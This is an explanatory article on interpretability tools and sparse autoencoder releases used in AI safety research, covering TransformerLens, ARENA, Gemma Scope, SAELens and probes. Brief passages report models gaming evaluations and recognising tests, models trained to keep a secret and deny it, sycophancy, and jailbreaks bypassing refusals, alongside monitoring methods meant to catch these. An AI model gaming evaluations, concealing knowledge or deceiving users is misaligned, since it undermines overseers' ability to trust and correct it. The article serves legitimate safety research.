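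Pandey then switched off the shared heads in the small Gemma model. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, and that the model can still judge facts without them. The accuracy check is less convincing for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after. Guessing would give about the same score on a true-or-false test, so the model may not have been able to judge these facts in the first place.

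The results for the largest models are also harder to interpret. Switching off the heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama did not have the expected effect, which Pandey attributes to other components carrying the same information. Removing the sycophancy signal from the whole model, however, did raise sycophancy by 27 percentage points. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 cut sycophantic answers tenfold, but the shared heads were still there. Training may therefore change a model's answers without removing the mechanism that produces sycophancy.

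Pandey writes that the study's choice of models was "constrained only by availability of a TransformerLens hook interface". To measure what each head contributes, a researcher needs that head's output weights separately, and TransformerLens arranges these weights in the same way for every model. *When Truth Is Overridden* used plain PyTorch hooks to study sycophancy, but it patched a whole layer at a time. Without TransformerLens, Pandey could have written separate code for each model family, but would probably have covered fewer of them.

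The third study, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), examined which models are easiest to explain. Its acknowledgements include thanks to the interpretability community for TransformerLens. The study located three types of circuit in six models and found that a model's size mattered less than the kind of attention it used. In the older kind, every head has its own stored information about earlier tokens. In grouped-query attention, which companies adopted to make models cheaper to run, several heads share it. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, stayed the same across different inputs and stopped working when the researchers removed those heads. Circuits in the other models were more spread out and harder to disable.

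This could help safety researchers decide which models to study, and it is encouraging that a cost-saving design also seems easier to inspect. But the six public models differ in many ways besides attention, including their training data, so the comparison can't establish that attention is the cause. TransformerLens' uniform labels suit studies like this one, which run the same experiment on models with different designs.

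### How ARENA teaches the libraries

Many newcomers first use TransformerLens in ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. Callum McDougall wrote its interpretability tutorials using the library, and the TransformerLens page recommends them as a starting point. Students first build GPT-2 from scratch, then learn the library by studying induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a later exercise, which also covers activation patching, they reproduce a well-known study of how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The exercises come with solutions and code to copy.

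ARENA teaches both TransformerLens and NNsight. *How ARENA course material gets made* says that the exercises on function vectors (activations that make a model perform a particular task) had "the secondary goal" of introducing NNsight. The introductory exercises do the same for TransformerLens.

McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". He was supporting a request for funding, but he had also written the tutorials and was in a good position to know. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, part of an online course, lists ARENA's TransformerLens and induction-head exercises among its main resources.

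TransformerLens has become a smaller part of the ARENA curriculum. *New ARENA material* describes eight new sets of exercises, five of them in a separate chapter on alignment science. The only prerequisite recommended for all eight is the exercise on building a transformer. *New ARENA material* calls the introduction to TransformerLens "very useful groundwork" for some of the sets, but students can skip it for the rest.

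A course like this gains users for a toolmaker efficiently, since each group of students learns the tool without the maintainers' help. It probably also affects what the students work on afterwards. Someone who has spent a week studying GPT-2's internals and already has working code has a good reason to choose it for a first project.

### Why so many studies used weak models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues on the NNsight team found that 60.6% of the recent interpretability papers they surveyed studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019 and papers that did no experiments on open-weight transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its MMLU score.

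Counting only the largest model in each paper makes this result stronger, because a paper that examined ten small models and one good one would count as studying a good one. However, the team had to estimate some scores from model size, and the sample depends on which papers one review cited. The team also found that the typical newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model in the research papers in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

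The team had an interest in partly blaming engineering and infrastructure, since they had built a system to solve that problem. The survey also did not ask researchers why they chose their models. Some surely chose small ones on purpose, in line with Nanda's advice to beginners. GPT-2 may be good enough for a question about how attention heads work in general. Research also takes time to publish, so a paper from the spring of 2023 could hardly have used a model released that February.

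Computing costs are another likely cause, and better software removes only some of them. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of collecting activations for 3 billion tokens of text, about half the length of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, that would take nearly a year.

More recent studies suggest that small teams can now work with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied whether Llama 3.3 70B represents internally that it is being tested. They trained simple classifiers on its activations, and the best one distinguished test prompts from real use fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The project took about 40 hours on one rented GPU. *Narrow Finetuning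 Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, found that comparing a model's activations before and after specialised training can reveal what the training was about, even when the model is reading unrelated text. Pandey's largest model had 72 billion parameters. These are individual examples rather than a new survey, but all three studied safety questions on models far more capable than GPT-2.

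The difficulty seems to have moved to models that need many GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reported that existing methods did not support such models as well as those that fit on one GPU. Another tool, *vLLM-Lens*, was released through a British government GitHub account in 2026. Its developers found that other tools did not support the largest models, could not run across several machines or were "prohibitively slow".

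They also argued that this matters for safety. Read and colleagues (2026) had found signs of a model gaming its evaluation in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and signs of a model recognising tests in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. If that pattern is common, researchers who study only small, convenient models will miss some of the behaviour they most need to understand.

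vLLM-Lens adds hooks to vLLM, a program that companies use to run models quickly for many customers at once. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, it collected activations about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM. Its makers ran the test on the computers for which they had tuned their own software, and they noted that a forthcoming version of NNsight was about as fast on a single GPU. On 16 GPUs, vLLM-Lens took under five minutes to test three lie-detecting classifiers on Kimi K2.5 with 371 conversations.

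Desai and colleagues, the vLLM-Lens team and the NNsight team were all announcing tools, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortcomings of existing ones. Pandey had no tool to promote, and said the library was the only limit on which models the study could include. Pandey's account is therefore better evidence that tools influence the choice of model, although in this case the library supported models large enough to be useful.

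vLLM-Lens is fast but gives less detail. It works only with the activations that pass from one layer to the next, so a researcher who wanted to repeat Pandey's study of individual heads on Kimi K2.5 would first have to add hooks to it. Neuronpedia's newer tool, interp-engine, is meant to offer both speed and detail. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) says that it is also built on vLLM and has 34 standard hook points that are the same for every architecture. When Lin's team checked its results against other interpretability tools, they found several cases in which the other tools had been producing incorrect outputs.

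## What did released sparse autoencoders save researchers from building?

TransformerLens and NNsight give researchers a model's activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers. For each token, Gemma 2 2B passes 2,304 numbers from one layer to the next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero and the rest are easier to interpret. Anyone with a good GPU can train a small SAE. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University gave away sets of SAEs covering every layer of a model, and few outsiders could have afforded to train these sets themselves.

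### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of n numbers, and computes a score for each of the M latents in its dictionary:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights and b_enc a list of learned constants. A fixed rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves a list of latent strengths, f. From these the decoder builds x̂, its approximation of the original activation:

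x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results. The number of latents, M, is much larger than n, and ranges from about 16,000 to a million in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error between the real activation and the approximation. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, and λ is the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and they would be no easier to read than the original activation.

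Gemma Scope uses a rule called JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. Each latent has its own learned threshold.

A toy SAE has three latents, each with a threshold of 0.5, and no constants. The encoder produces the scores (0.8, 0.3, −0.2), and JumpReLU turns them into (0.8, 0, 0). If the first latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the decoder's approximation is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64). The true activation is (0.5, 0.6), so the squared error is 0.02² + 0.04² = 0.002. With λ set to 0.001, the one active latent adds 0.001, which makes the loss 0.003. A second active latent would add another 0.001, so it would lower the loss only if it removed more than half of the squared error.

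Earlier SAEs used a simpler rule, ReLU, which removes only negative scores and would have kept the 0.3. Another common rule, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for every token. JumpReLU lets the number vary, so a complicated passage can have more active latents than a simple one. Google DeepMind described JumpReLU in its Gemma Scope paper as slightly better than the alternatives at balancing accuracy against sparsity. Human raters found JumpReLU latents about as easy to interpret as TopK latents.

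People who downloaded Gemma Scope avoided the difficulty of training JumpReLU SAEs as well as the computing bill. A tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the same latents active, so training gets no signal about which way to move it. Google DeepMind used an approximation with a setting that needed careful tuning, because the thresholds did not learn at all if it was too low. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that JumpReLU SAEs were very difficult to train with Google DeepMind's original method, which needed long runs of about 2 billion tokens, and suggests that this may be why practitioners rarely used them.

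### What Gemma Scope would have cost a university

Gemma Scope provides SAEs for three locations in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The first is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second is the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The main release has over 400 SAEs with a total of more than 30 million latents, although many of the latents probably overlap. Google DeepMind also trained versions with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

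Google DeepMind said the project used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It did not give a price, but its technical details allow a rough estimate. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. A typical run of 8 billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, would therefore take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training one such SAE would cost about $390.

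The full suite is far more expensive. It took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which was about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the suite needed about 6.3 × 10²². Each chip was doing about 62 trillion useful operations a second, so repeating the work would take about 280,000 chip-hours and cost about $560,000 at about $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips or an academic discount could lower this, while failed runs would raise it.

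Storage could cost almost as much. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping all 20 pebibytes of activations would cost about $450,000 a month. A university group could avoid most of this cost by working on one location at a time, but the work would take much longer. For Gemma 2 9B, each location in each layer needs about 100 tebibytes, which would cost roughly $2,200 a month.

A group would also have had to write the software. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte of data from disk every second. The team wanted to train several at once, so it built shared servers that read each activation once and passed it to every training job that needed it. A university could probably have built something similar, but it might have taken a doctoral student many months.

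Most research questions don't need 2,000 SAEs. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) describes a small SAE that took about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card, including collecting the activations. At the stated collection speed, it used at most about 78 million tokens, a fiftieth of the number in the shortest Gemma Scope run, so it may be less accurate. But a researcher who wants to study one layer can train a usable SAE over a weekend.

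Gemma Scope saved the most work for researchers who needed SAEs for many layers at once, such as those tracing a computation from a model's input to its output. Google DeepMind noted that earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and that some of the largest SAEs were for closed models that outsiders could not study. Gemma Scope also made it easier to choose a level of sparsity, because users could compare several finished versions instead of training their own.

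The released SAEs still make errors, so a model gets worse at predicting text when a researcher replaces its activations with an SAE's approximations. Google DeepMind measured this effect for the suite and reported that it was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on a multilingual collection of European parliamentary proceedings, probably because the training text was mainly English. A safety team that wants to study jailbreaks in other languages should therefore check the SAEs on those languages first.

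Larger SAEs approximate activations more accurately, but sometimes they only split a general latent into several specific ones. Google DeepMind released SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same data, so that others could study this effect. It also acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure SAE quality.

### What Gemma Scope 2 added

Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025 and covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. It covers every layer of every model, whereas the first release covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first release.

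The SAEs for chat models are probably the most useful addition for safety research. A base model only continues text, while companies train a chat model to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers who want to know how a refusal works, or how a jailbreak gets around it, need to study the chat model. The first Gemma Scope had SAEs for only three layers of one chat model. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind further trained the SAEs from each base model on real users' prompts and the chat model's own replies.

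The team also trained transcoders for every layer. An SAE approximates the activation it receives, so an SAE on an MLP's output can show what the MLP produced but not how. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active latents. If a researcher holds the attention fixed, the effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, so doubling the first doubles its contribution to the second. The researcher can then calculate how much each latent contributed to an answer, which is much harder through the original MLP.

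Transcoders had been a weak point of the first release. Google DeepMind trained one set, for Gemma 2 2B, and found that it harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the same MLPs did. An earlier study of GPT-2 had found the opposite. The team listed several possible explanations, including a mistake in its own code or the earlier study's. For Gemma 3, it offered transcoders with a direct connection from the input to the output:

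ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The last term handles the linear part of what the MLP does, so the latents only have to represent the rest. These "skip transcoders" were more accurate, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends them for tracing circuits.

SAEs and ordinary transcoders cover one layer each, but a model can spread a concept over several layers, so the release also includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Crosscoders approximate the residual stream at four layers together. Each latent reads from one layer and helps approximate that layer and later ones, so it can't use information that the model has not yet computed. Cross-layer transcoders do the same for MLPs, across every layer. In the team's tests, they produced simpler maps of a model's computation than single-layer transcoders did.

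Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it contributes to. In a 26-layer model, 26 single-layer transcoders have 26 sets of directions, while a cross-layer transcoder has 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351. Google DeepMind reduced the compute needed by starting from the finished single-layer components, but released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Researchers who want to trace circuits in the 27-billion-parameter model have to use single-layer transcoders.

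The team also tried to fix known flaws in its older SAEs. Some latents were active on a large share of all tokens, which makes them hard to interpret. A new penalty on such latents eliminated all those active more than 10% of the time. Another flaw was feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "starts with the letter S" fails to activate on certain words because a more specific latent activates instead. To reduce this, the team used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to produce a reasonable approximation by itself.

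### How Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope compare

Llama Scope has 256 SAEs and transcoders for one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They come in two sizes for each of four locations in each of 32 layers. OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope* lists SlimPajama, a public text collection, as the training data. Google DeepMind and Alibaba used private data, so OpenMOSS's work is easier for outsiders to reproduce. OpenMOSS labels its larger attention SAEs "not recommended" because many of their latents are never active. A user who trained similar SAEs from scratch might have taken weeks to discover this.

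*Qwen-Scope* covers more models but fewer locations in each model. Its 14 groups of SAEs cover seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, including two mixture-of-experts models. Six of the seven are base versions. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544. The SAEs cover only the residual stream and use the TopK rule, which keeps exactly 50 or 100 latents active for each token. The suite includes no transcoders, so it is better for finding and changing concepts than for tracing how a model computes an answer.

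| Suite | Models | Locations | Licence | Main intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders for 2B | CC BY 4.0 | Safety and interpretability research |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Ten Gemma 3 models | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders; multi-layer components | CC BY 4.0 | Safety research on complex behaviour, especially in chat models |
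| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Attention, MLP and residual stream; transcoders | Apache 2.0 | Interpretability research |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Custom Qwen licence | Model development and interpretability research |

The first three suites have standard licences that let people use, change and republish the weights, even commercially, if they credit the makers. The language models have separate licences. Qwen-Scope is more restrictive. A caution on one of its download pages prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", as well as producing harmful content that violates "socialist core values". Violators automatically lose their permission, and the project's owner has the final say on what the caution means.

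This could matter for safety work, where a researcher might test whether a latent controls refusal by switching it off and checking whether the model starts answering dangerous requests. The test interferes with the model and can produce harmful text. A university study would presumably count as scientific research, but a commercial auditor running the same test for a client would have less reason to assume that it does.

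Safety researchers can also use the latents in Alibaba Cloud's suite, which the company promotes partly as a way to improve models. A developer can suppress a Chinese-language latent to keep Chinese text out of English answers, and a safety researcher can suppress a latent linked to deception in the same way.

### SAELens and a silent loading error

Each maker stores its SAEs in its own format, with its own names and settings. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, hides most of these differences. The user passes a release name and an SAE identifier to one function, which downloads the weights and returns an object that can encode and decode activations. This makes SAELens the closest the field has to a common loader. Google DeepMind recommends it on a download page for Gemma Scope 2, OpenMOSS links to it, and SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* lists SAEs from Qwen-Scope.

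SAELens accepts activations from TransformerLens, NNsight or plain PyTorch, so researchers can keep the library they already know. It can also attach an SAE to a running model and add the approximation error back in, so that the model behaves exactly as before until the researcher changes a latent. Without this correction, a change in the model's answer could come from the SAE's inaccuracy instead of the experiment.

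A common loader can also spread mistakes. Luo, Liang and Xuan found one while testing whether SAE latents give precise control over refusal (*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, 2026). Llama Scope's files contain a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3555 and a normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size before they enter the encoder. SAELens version 6.44.2 applied neither automatically, so the researchers had to write the computation themselves. They also had to exclude the marker at the start of every text when calculating the normalisation, because its activations are abnormally large. Leaving out any of these steps produced "degenerate feature activations and uninterpretable interventions".

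In the toy SAE from earlier, if the loader leaves out the threshold and removes only negative scores, (0.8, 0.3, −0.2) becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0), and a latent that should be silent appears active. In an SAE with 32,000 latents, thousands could appear active on every token. If the loader applies the threshold but doesn't multiply the activations by four, as the SAE requires, the scores shrink to (0.2, 0.075, −0.05), and every latent is silent. A researcher looking for a "deception" latent could then conclude that the model has no such concept.

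The program doesn't crash in either case, because the encoder can multiply any list of numbers of the right length. Luo and colleagues were comparing Gemma with Llama, so a loading error that affected only Llama could have looked like a difference between the two models. Someone testing SAEs as a safety technique could have reported a loading error as a failure of the technique. This account comes from one team and describes one version of SAELens, but anyone who loaded Llama Scope the same way without the extra steps would have had the same problem.

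Google DeepMind had designed Gemma Scope to prevent this. It also normalised activations during training, dividing each one by a constant C, but before release it multiplied the SAEs' thresholds and bias terms by C so that users could give them raw activations. For example, dividing an activation by 10 and comparing it with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as comparing the original activation with 5. The change took a few lines of algebra and removed one possible mistake for every later user.

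TransformerLens can cause another error because its older versions, as described in the previous section, simplify a model's parameters on loading, which changes the activations. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that this "may break your SAE" and tells users to load models without the simplification. But Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 2 transcoders on activations from a partly simplified model, and published the TransformerLens settings needed to reproduce those activations. A researcher who uses SAEs and transcoders from the same release may therefore need to load the same model in two ways.

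A simple check catches many of these errors. Most makers publish the average number of active latents for each SAE, and users can compare it with their own. *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, by ShayanShamsi, describes this check on a Gemma Scope SAE that should have had about 68 active latents per token. The first token had 5,245, and most of the others had between 60 and 150. The mismatch may not have been a loading error. The SAE was trained on the base model, but ShayanShamsi was using the chat model. Google DeepMind had also left the starting marker out of the SAE's training data, so a strange result on the first token was to be expected. Users should also measure how closely the SAE approximates the original activations, since a badly loaded SAE would probably do this poorly.

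### Why the weights lose value as models age

An SAE's directions are meaningful only for the layer and model it was trained on. Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers per token in its residual stream and Qwen3.5-27B has 5,120, so an SAE trained on one can't take the other's activations as input. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096, so an SAE trained on one would run on the other, but the results would be meaningless. The two models learned their internal representations separately, so the third number in one has no particular relation to the third number in the other.

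Closely related models are an exception. Google DeepMind found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself, judged by how much they harmed the model's predictions. The team guessed that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses concepts it already has. Alibaba also considers it reasonable in most cases to use its base-model SAEs on later versions of the same model. More extensive retraining may call for new SAEs. The OpenMOSS team made a set for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. These SAEs are available through Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1*.

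SAEs for a new generation of models can arrive months after the models themselves. Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope about a month after Gemma 2, but Gemma Scope 2 came about nine months after Gemma 3. Other tools and teaching materials also need updating. The standard TransformerLens code did not support Gemma 3, so researchers who wanted to use it with the new SAEs needed a trial version of its next release. ARENA planned to rewrite its exercises for the new suite.

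Researchers can use old weights to check earlier results or study questions that don't require a recent model. Luo and colleagues were still using the first Gemma Scope in 2026. But Gemma 2 can't show how a newer model behaves during long reasoning or as an agent, where many safety researchers expect the most serious problems. The first release therefore became less useful for studying current risks.

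When a suite's original maker doesn't update it for newer models, outsiders can train some of the missing SAEs. Qwen-Scope stops at Qwen3.5, so someone else trained an SAE for each of the 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, compared with at least 4 billion tokens of general text for the SAEs in Gemma Scope. The aim was to make the model generate code faster, so these SAEs may be of little use for studying refusal or deception.

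A third Gemma Scope is also uncertain. The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 said the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but still hoped others would find the release useful.

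## What has safety research found with the released autoencoders?

When it released Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind credited the first suite with enabling safety research on why models hallucinate, how to identify secrets a model has learned, and how to train safer models. Other researchers have used released SAEs to steer models, block jailbreaks and monitor conversations. The SAEs usually did something useful, but simpler methods often did as well or better when researchers tried them.

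### How a model recognises what it doesn't know

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) studied what happens inside a model before it invents facts about an unfamiliar name or declines to answer. The paper asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. It classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong.

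They then recorded which Gemma Scope latents were active on the last token of each name. To find latents that detect unknown entities, they took the share of unknown entities that activated each latent and subtracted the share of known entities that did. For example, a latent active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known players would score 0.85. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four categories, so that a latent specific to basketball wouldn't rank highly. The highest-ranked latents were near the middle of the model. One latent for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown entities was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

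Changing these latents also changed the chat model's behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more weakly.

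The study also explained part of the mechanism. Attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name paid less attention to it when the "unknown" latent was stronger. The SAEs were trained on the base model but also worked on the chat model, so chat training probably reused a mechanism the base model already had.

It is less clear that the researchers needed SAEs. They had already sorted the entities into known and unknown, so they could have found a direction by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Their main controls were random latents and random directions. These rule out the possibility that any large change to the activations produces refusals, but they can't show that the SAE found a better direction than subtraction would have.

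Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent linked to uncertainty. This latent partly predicted wrong answers, scoring 0.73 where guessing scores 0.5. It came from a different SAE release because Gemma Scope had no SAEs for the small chat model.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each model hints at a secret word but never says it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints. For most methods of uncovering the word, they collected ten responses from each model and counted the models whose word they found at least once.

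| Method | Uses activations? | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another model | No | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three turns of the game | No | 70% |
| Giving the hints to another model to guess from | No | 95% |
| SAE, one guess per response | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, one guess per response | Yes | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses per response | Yes | 55% |
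| Logit lens, five guesses per response | Yes | 75% |

The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one and lists the words they would predict. It needs no extra training, yet it did at least as well as the Gemma Scope SAE. The secrets were single words, which suits the logit lens, and the team thought SAEs might adapt better to more complicated secrets. The team also gave little weight to the 95% figure, since a model with a hidden objective wouldn't give hints about it.

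The team made the test harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Besides the guessing game, it trained some models to know the user's gender and others to follow an encoded instruction, and to deny it when asked. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from each method's output. The encoded instruction required Llama 3.3 70B, so Gemma Scope covered only two of the three settings.

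Many latents are active on almost any text, so to pick the informative ones, the team multiplied each latent's average activation by log(1/d), where d is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. A latent active on 1% of tokens scores about 6.6 times as high as one with the same average activation that is active on half of them. Descriptions of the chosen latents, or words associated with them, improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Information taken in the same way from the original models mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the secret.

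Methods that used only text did even better. The researchers started the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is", or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. The SAEs did worse partly because a model can refuse to answer a direct question without activating its internal representation of the secret.

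In an earlier draft, methods that read activations had looked unrealistically good because the narrow training data had biased the models' activations towards the secret, much as in the study of narrow fine-tuning described earlier. The researchers fixed this by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

All the methods had the same auditor and the same kinds of prompt, so this is a fairer test of the SAEs than the hallucination study. SAEs could still become more useful if developers train models to resist the text-only tricks, or if a service doesn't let testers write part of the model's reply.

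### Changing what a model learns

The third use is concept ablation during fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model on a narrow task can accidentally teach it something else, such as a bias in the examples. In concept ablation, the developer finds a direction that represents the unwanted concept and removes it from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without it. For an activation x and a direction d of length 1, the operation is

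x′ = x − (x · d)d

If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

An SAE can supply d along with a readable description of it. This could help a developer who hasn't yet seen the bad behaviour and so has no examples from which to calculate a direction. But the removal works the same way wherever d comes from, so a safer model doesn't by itself show that the SAE was necessary. The developer would also have to try directions found without an SAE.

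Outsiders have used Gemma Scope 2 to study fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests. Chopra then compared activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After training on logical inference, the similarity in a late layer was 0.96 for the raw activations but only 0.56 for the SAE latents.

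Chopra then looked up the most affected latents on Neuronpedia and concluded that safety training changed early layers more than the other tasks did. Chopra, an independent researcher, would have needed much more time and computing power without the SAEs and their labels. Part of the drop to 0.56 may come from how SAEs work, because a small change in an activation can push a latent across its threshold and switch it on or off.

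### Why Google DeepMind made SAEs a lower priority

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test prompts differed from the training examples, as real attacks often would. The team called probes "actually really good and cheap" and said that this result and parallel work had led it to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being. Seven of the eight authors had also worked on Gemma Scope, so they had reason to want SAEs to succeed.

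A linear probe calculates a score for each activation:

score = w · x + b

Researchers fit a probe's w and b to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. An SAE's encoder calculates the same kind of score for each latent before it applies the threshold, but the SAE learns its directions from unlabelled text. A probe could therefore learn the same direction as any latent. The SAE has an advantage in detecting a single known concept mainly when the labelled examples are too few or too misleading for the probe to find a good direction.

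In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They found no consistent gain over simpler methods. SAEs had also looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but the researchers got similar results without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also warned that an SAE's approximation error may be a poor indicator of how useful it is.

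These two teams shared some members, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, so their findings aren't fully independent. Both asked whether SAEs help detect a concept that researchers can already label, and compared SAEs with methods that had the same labels.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) mentions more favourable results. In one study, SAE latents did better than raw activations at safety classification. In another, SAE-based probes detected personal data in live traffic at the Japanese company Rakuten, and worked better than other probes on real traffic. Goodfire, which worked on the Rakuten system, nevertheless advises against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance.

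### A smaller topic monitor

Mallagundla and Patel tested that advice. They wanted to detect when a company's chatbot drifts off topic, such as when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They generated 10,000 conversations on seven topics and trained small detectors to label each token as Gemma 3 wrote it. Some detectors received 1,500 latents from Gemma Scope 2, chosen using the topic labels. Others received the raw activations, which came to 25,600 numbers per token for the 4-billion-parameter model.

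On the larger model, the detectors were about equally accurate with and without latents. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives every topic equal weight, one type of detector scored 96.4 with latents and 96.3 without, and another scored 95.5 with latents and 97.5 without. The main benefit of latents was that the detectors could be smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those that used raw activations.

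However, those sizes exclude the 3.84 million encoder weights needed to calculate the latents. With these added, the detector that shrank most has about 5.9 million parameters instead of 20.7 million, and the one that shrank least has 7.4 million instead of 9.7 million. The detectors are therefore 1.3 to 3.5 times smaller. The main comparison also left out other ways to shrink the input, which might have saved as much. The latents do have readable labels, so an engineer can check what the detector relies on.

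### Steering works better with the right latents

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Using their AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues (2025) found SAEs much worse at this than most alternatives. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents.

People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, but a latent that detects a word may not make the model say that word. Arad and colleagues describe a Gemma Scope latent that activates on the word "primary". When they strengthened it, the model wrote nothing about primary things. At high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in a later layer, led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

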